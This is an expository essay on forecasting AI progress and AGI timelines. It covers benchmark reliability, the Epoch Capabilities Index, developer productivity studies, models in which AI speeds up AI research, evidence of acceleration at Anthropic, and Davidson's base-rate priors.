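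SWE-bench Verified had similar trouble. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate is not an estimate for the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit ones that models often failed.

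The audit also found contamination: leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors do not simply cancel. Faulty tests matter most when scores are high, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Contamination can increase with each new model as more solutions circulate online. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

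FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems on which Epoch AI tested models. Epoch therefore compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it could not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

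A score also depends on the software that runs the model (the harness or scaffold), which controls what tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets and what it keeps in view during a long task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

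The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the score to use when comparing them. A company that wanted the puzzles solved would use whatever software worked best, so 99.9% is closer to what the model can achieve in practice. The best score in July was 30.2%, and a forecaster who charted 99.9% next to it would wrongly attribute the gain from better software to two months of progress in models.

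Tools and repeated attempts also affect benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. GPT-5 solved roughly one-quarter of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across 32 runs.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

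Because each benchmark works only over a limited range, Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the 2025 paper in which Ho and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, its slope α_b is large and its S-curve is steep.

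The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models, adjusting all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to reproduce the scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both tests. The formula fits well on benchmarks with more than 40 results, where it explains on average 81% of the variation in scores. It does worst on new, hard tests, where nearly all models are on the flat bottom of the curve. The researchers think the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such tests.

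The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

The effect of an extra point of ability on a benchmark score depends on where the model is on the curve. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per point, a model at 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. The three ten-point gains in ability add 38, 38 and 10 percentage points.

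### A change of pace in 2024

The index can be used to test whether AI progress has sped up, which is hard to tell from individual tests because they keep saturating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, with the meeting point estimated from the data. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, and the top score rose about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the change could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

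Ho and colleagues tested a similar procedure on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. On the real data, their procedure found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the twofold threshold they had set for a detection.

The date of the bend also doesn't quite fit the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after the whole interval estimated for the bend. But the fit uses two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused one, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher scores in time. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results left out of the fit. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with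 reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. An update with data to 1 September 2026 puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

The update's trend line for reasoning models gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra came out that day, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts it at 167. One model is weak evidence, but its score is within the interval and does not suggest that the trend had slowed or sped up again by then.

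The 2026 report found the same acceleration in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers have trained models less for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

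### Why no score marks AGI

A forecaster can turn a steady trend into a date only by choosing a target score, and the index provides no basis for choosing one. Its numbers are arbitrary and its scale has no maximum. To take two invented targets, a score rising 14 points a year from Astra's 167 would reach 180 in August 2027 and 200 in January 2029.

Even if people took the same benchmarks, a single ability score couldn't rank them and models correctly on both simple visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse has been true of many models. A single score also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

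The mix of benchmarks also affects the score. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much in the fit, even with no new test data. An index built mainly from mathematics and coding tests can keep rising while a system still cannot do some part of a job that AGI would require.

Forecasters can set an AGI target for an index by converting its points into time horizons. Among models with both measurements, Ho and colleagues' ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The target's accuracy depends on the forecaster's judgment about how long a time horizon AGI needs.

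### What happens when people use the models

The best-known test of AI's effect on real programming is a randomised trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

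The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, yet the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20%. The trial covered a small group of experts working on large projects they knew very well, where outside help is worth least, and the models it tested are long out of date. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is harder to dismiss, because many later claims about productivity rely on workers' own estimates of time saved.

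METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR was more concerned about the tasks developers left out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR changed the design because it could no longer get a representative sample of work done without AI.

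In another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. METR measured that inconsistency by having them also review the original human solutions, all of which the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

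The rejected changes broke other code, failed to fix the problem properly or fell short of the project's standards. This does not mean that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The models also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

### More code than software

Since then, AI has written a rapidly growing share of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

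The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period there were 310 later, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, after adjusting for author, month and size. That would be good evidence of quality if reviewers had remained equally strict, but the review process was changing at the same time. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got such changes approved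 faster and with less scrutiny than its core members. Acceptance rates from everyday use are therefore weaker evidence of quality than the METR study, which asked maintainers to judge every change.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed AI-written code further, to finished software. It combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar ones who had not. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use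 did not increase.

The economists explain the shrinking gains by weak links, steps in production that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weights for the two inputs, multiplying the AI input by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI input raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in code can produce a small increase in software.

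Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The abstract of the data release for the published study (2026) reports a resulting 3.6% increase in code contributions. The preprint appeared in June 2025, so it mainly reflects tools less autonomous than today's.

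The effect looks larger at OpenAI. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the company's public Codex project and used three AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier and 1% in late 2025. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would not have built all the same things. For the typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

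### Overstated ability or slow adoption

One explanation for the gap between scores and output is that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are. Naam argues this, saying that real work is messier than tasks a program can mark. In a software project, someone also has to decide what to build, fit it into existing code and keep it working for years. The maintainers' rejections are the best evidence for this view because they depend on the code itself, not on a company's habits or its customers' demand. In METR's maintainers study, the maintainers' acceptance rate also rose almost 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, which is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

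The other explanation is that organisations have not yet adapted to what models can do. Companies designed their review, testing and release procedures for the pace of human programmers, and writing code faster does not shorten the queue for approval. People also have limited time for apps, so flat total use may be a poor measure of the quality of new ones. Productivity studies take months to run and publish, and better tools are available by the time they appear. Within about a year, METR's estimate for its original developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up, and many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. On this view, output could rise sharply once companies reorganise around the tools, even if the models stop improving.

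Demirer and colleagues' results fit two explanations of why people may still limit output. AI may be unable to do the remaining steps, or companies may not yet have let it try. The company in He and colleagues' study started letting AI review and approve changes, but we cannot tell from its acceptance figures whether the software got worse. A good test would use 2026 models and have independent experts judge finished projects, some made with AI reviewers and others with human reviewers.

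Slow adoption hardly delays an Automated Coder, since leading AI labs are among the quickest to use their own tools, but a lack of skills that benchmarks don't measure would delay it directly. Both could delay Transformative AI, if one dates it by its effect on the economy.

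## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

AI labs use their own models to do AI research, so a better model can help produce its successor sooner. Research yields better algorithms, better algorithms raise effective compute, and more effective compute produces a more capable model that can take over more of the research. A forecast that extrapolates the past growth rate of effective compute leaves out this feedback loop, and its date will be too late if the loop is strong.

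A forecast that ignores AI's contribution to AI research will put the milestone too late, by an amount that depends on when AI begins to help. If people do nearly all the research until a few months before the milestone, AI's help can bring it forward by only a few months. If AI already doubles the pace of progress when six years of work remain at the earlier pace, it brings the milestone forward by three years, or more if its help keeps growing.

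### Davidson's model of gradual automation

In 2023 Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model, which adds the loop to Cotra's approach. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it, Davidson based the compute requirement for AGI on the brain, as Cotra had, and split software and hardware research into many tasks that AI gradually takes over as effective compute grows. The pace of automation depends on how much effective compute AI needs to do every task, and on the gap between that amount and the amount it needs to do 20% of them.

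Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks at 10^28 FLOP and all of them at 10^32, and the share rises evenly with each order of magnitude. At 10^29 it can do 40%, and at 10^31 it can do 80%. If the gap between 20% and 100% were only two orders of magnitude, AI would not reach 20% until 10^30 and would contribute less before 10^32. For a fixed endpoint, a wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier, even though the transition takes longer.

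Even when AI automates most research tasks, the remaining tasks still take people's time, which limits the speedup. Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does a fraction f of the work at negligible cost. The staff can then move to the remaining tasks and get through 1/(1 − f) times as much research as before, which is 1.25 times as much when AI does 20% of the work, twice as much at 50%, and ten times as much at 90%.

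AI researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas, and automating their work does not supply any. A common formula for combining labour with experiment compute is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the total research input, and L and C are labour and experiment compute relative to today's levels. The equal weights are only for illustration. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is close to zero, ten times as much labour with compute unchanged gives about 3.2 times as much research, and there is no upper limit. When ρ is −1, the same increase in labour gives only 1.8 times as much research, and even unlimited labour can't more than double it. Forecasters call this limit a compute bottleneck.

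### The research equation

Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a type that economists developed to relate research effort to technological progress. In a simple version,

yearly growth of S = k × R^λ / S^φ

S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply physical compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much a larger research input helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as S rises.

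If AI doubles R once and then stops improving, software progress speeds up only temporarily. As S rises above its old path, further improvements become harder to find, and the growth rate falls back to its old level. S stays higher than it would have been by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). The AI Futures Project's earlier model, from April 2025, left out this effect and so overstated what early AI help would do.

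For the loop to keep accelerating progress, R has to grow along with S. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and labour is the only input that matters. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−φ), so progress accelerates if λ/φ, the returns to research, is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, each doubling of S takes 7% less time than the one before, while with φ = 0.8 each takes 15% longer. A compute bottleneck makes acceleration less likely, because the extra AI researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments.

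An invented example shows how much this can change a forecast date. Suppose the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude. Physical compute adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and software adds 0.4 when people do all the research. Without help from AI, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI raises the speed of software research by 1/(1 − f), it takes 2.3 years. If experiment compute limits the gain as in the case where ρ is −1, it takes 3.4 years. This calculation leaves out rising difficulty, which would lengthen the two shorter times.

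With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040, though reruns with newer data give much earlier dates. Epoch AI's GATE uses the same method to estimate how much compute AGI needs, based on the brain, and how much automating tasks speeds up research. It includes this feedback loop in a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on compute. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model describes well what happens after AI has taken over all AI research.

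### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project kept the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but stopped basing the compute requirement on the brain. By December 2025 its forecasters thought the performance of existing AI systems was better evidence. Their model treats METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. A forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the model converts that into an effective compute requirement. Slower growth in chips or staff delays the Automated Coder's forecast arrival, and faster research brings it forward.

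The model defines an Automated Coder as an AI that could replace all the human coders at today's leading lab and do as much work as they would without AI, while running on 5% of the lab's compute. It estimates how much coding labour people and AI supply together at each level of ability, then combines this with experiment compute to calculate the pace of software progress. In most simulations, software contributes more than physical compute to the remaining progress towards AGI.

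Because many inputs are uncertain, the program runs many simulations. In each run, it draws a value for every uncertain input from a distribution the forecaster chose, then calculates one possible history. The arrival dates from all the runs make up the forecast. The draws are partly correlated, so a run in which coding ability improves quickly also tends to have fast growth in research judgment. Data support only some of the inputs, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

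When AI has taken over the coding, researchers can set up experiments much faster but still have a limited number of chips to run them on. Choosing the right experiments and learning more from each then matters more, a skill the project calls research taste. In August 2026 its forecasters assumed that the best researcher gets about four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. They based their estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. In the model, an AI whose taste matches the best human's counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected such an AI about a year after the Automated Coder.

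From then on, better taste alone could not keep speeding up progress in the median case, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last. Research can also accelerate in the other runs, because the labs keep adding chips. The August version made very fast growth less likely by requiring the lab to train a new model before it can benefit from its latest improvements.

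### How the Automated Coder dates moved

The project's posts in 2026 gave the following medians, which include adjustments that the forecasters made to the model's output.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | none |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

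The December row uses the figures from the April post. The December post itself put the two medians slightly later, in 2030 and mid-2032.

The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project had adopted METR's enlarged task set and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

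In a simple exponential model, these two changes bring the forecast forward by about two years. Getting from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes to three years of work takes 12.3 doublings. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half removes 18 months, and lowering the target removes another six. But the full model, which includes other influences on growth, moved his median by about a year and a half.

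The August changes were smaller for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was still 2070, while Kokotajlo's was April 2030. Kokotajlo had a further reason for confidence in early dates. In April 2025 the project had published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the measures they graded cover only the early part of the scenario, before AI was supposed to speed up research very much.

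### Coding uplift as an input

By August the project had become dissatisfied with the time horizon, mainly because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs. It therefore added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading labs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially, at least until AI is close to full automation:

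time = doubling time × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2 in August 2026, U = 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess, which is uplift minus 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues give the resulting date as May 2028. The table shows the formula's results when one input changes.

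| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | early 2030 |

This method's main advantage over time horizons is that the requirement hardly matters. The forecast instead depends on present uplift and its growth, which are both hard to measure.

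Kokotajlo's lowest plausible figure for present uplift was 1.04, from METR's second developer trial (2026). The held-back tasks probably made that trial's estimate too low. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. At the other extreme, an April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

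The growth rate comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo used five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are not very comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

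Kokotajlo points out that steady exaggeration would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. But people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's first developer trial had already shown that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

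A survey by METR (2026) suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The excess over 1 doubled in about seven months between the first two dates, but their forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months. If coding uplift at the labs grew at the forecast rate, the model would put the Automated Coder in late 2033, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged. Respondents thought AI had tripled their speed, so value is a stricter measure than coding speed, which the model uses.

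Measuring how much code people produce is a way to check AI's effect without relying on their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. He assumed that code had not become more verbose and that each line was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that far more code led to only 30% more software releases, which is a reason to doubt his assumption, although a lab's research code does not have to become a product to be useful.

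### Revenue as an input

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, and it reflects what customers pay for, not just what they say is useful. The simple extrapolation reaches the size of the world economy at the end of 2031, but it is weak because the growth rate is unstable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. From the same starting point, the 2024 rate gives 2033 and the 2026 rate gives early 2030.

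Todd attributes the apparent acceleration largely to a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two such companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue rises 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Combined revenue might grow at Anthropic's rate once Anthropic makes up most of the total, but Anthropic could also find tenfold growth harder at that size.

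The AI Futures Model forecasts revenue from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of from the date. So far, the leading company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If the pace of data-centre construction slows AI progress, forecast revenue growth slows too. The forecasters expect revenue to grow only five- to sevenfold a year from here. They still have to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, which also depends on its prices and how many chips it reserves for customers.

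Kokotajlo got similar dates from methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because each method sets only the ability an Automated Coder needs, and the same projections of compute and research progress then turn that ability into a date. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

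### How strong the loop already is

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automated research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. By the earlier formula, 26% automation would speed up research about 1.35-fold. This estimate is rough because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Claude also helps with the rest.

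METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical pace, based on an unusually close study of the lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

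Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic really is accelerating faster than its competitors, its own pace is the one to use when forecasting when the first lab will reach a milestone. But if its earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent doubling is a measurement error.

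To count as evidence of the loop, a faster pace must also come from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 2^0.8.

Anthropic's staff described much larger gains in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. If the 12-fold and 1.7-fold figures were both right, a twelvefold increase in labour would have sped up progress only 1.7-fold.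 Either a strong compute bottleneck or exaggerated self-reports would produce such a difference. The difference also shows why a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR adds that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

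Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when its public risk report said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July could already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The August statement is weak evidence against a strong feedback loop, because the estimate behind it was so close to two.

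Data on real work inside other companies are stronger evidence against it. Naam argues that records from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than benchmark trends imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail.

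These findings are compatible with METR's. METR learned that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that needs frequent correction can still save researchers a lot of time. The OpenAI and Google records are stronger evidence against forecasts that the loop will soon run without people, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to manage long, messy projects alone.

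Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts sharply in November. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by then. Among the simulated histories that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this ruled out many histories with faster growth. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, staff-reported uplift and Anthropic's automation levels gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi, who had expected something like METR's result, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

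Selecting rare histories is a risky way to correct a model. If the model gave the actual outcome a low probability, some of its assumptions may be wrong, and the selected histories share those assumptions. The project looked for faulty assumptions but reached no firm conclusion. The selection also treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3-fold. If 80% of that were due to AI, the loop would be adding about a fifth to the pace of progress, which is within the 1.15- to 1.3-fold range Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

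## Forecasts from base rates

Models of automated research combine many assumptions about how AI develops, and a mistake in any one can move the forecast date by years. Forecasts from base rates avoid most of these assumptions by relying on how similar cases turned out, an approach called the outside view.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed this approach most fully. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began, and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

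### Laplace's rule and its flaw

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first sunrise every value of that chance is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1) / (N + 2).

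Laplace's rule treats each year without AGI like a sunrise. By the start of 2020 there had been 64 such years, so the chance of another was 65/66. The chance of 16 more in a row was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule starts with so high an estimate that it is still too high after 64 years without AGI. With no observations, the rule gives a probability of one half, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

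### Starting from one in 300

Davidson's solution was to choose the first-trial probability, p, separately. After n failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is

1 / (n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson's central value was 1/300, which 64 failures reduce to 1/364. The same cancelling as before gives the chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

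For 2020 to 2036, this is 16 / (64 + 16 + 299) = 16/379, or 4.2%, which agrees with Davidson's figure.

The 64 failures make little difference because someone who expected success in about one year out of 300 would not find them surprising. Davidson also considered counting each failure twice, which only lowers the result to 3.6%. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. A forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

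The table shows how the result depends on p and on the year in which one starts counting.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 100 years | By 2036, counting from 2000 | By 2036, counting from 1956 | By 2036, counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

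The argument for starting in 2000 is that a billion dollars could first buy a computer as fast as the brain around then, by Carlsmith's central estimate. Another possible start is about 1650, when philosophers began trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols, but people did far less research per year in the 17th century than they do today. When Davidson started from 5000 BC and weighted each year by its technological progress, he added only 139 trials, which lowered the estimate from 4.2% to 3.1%.

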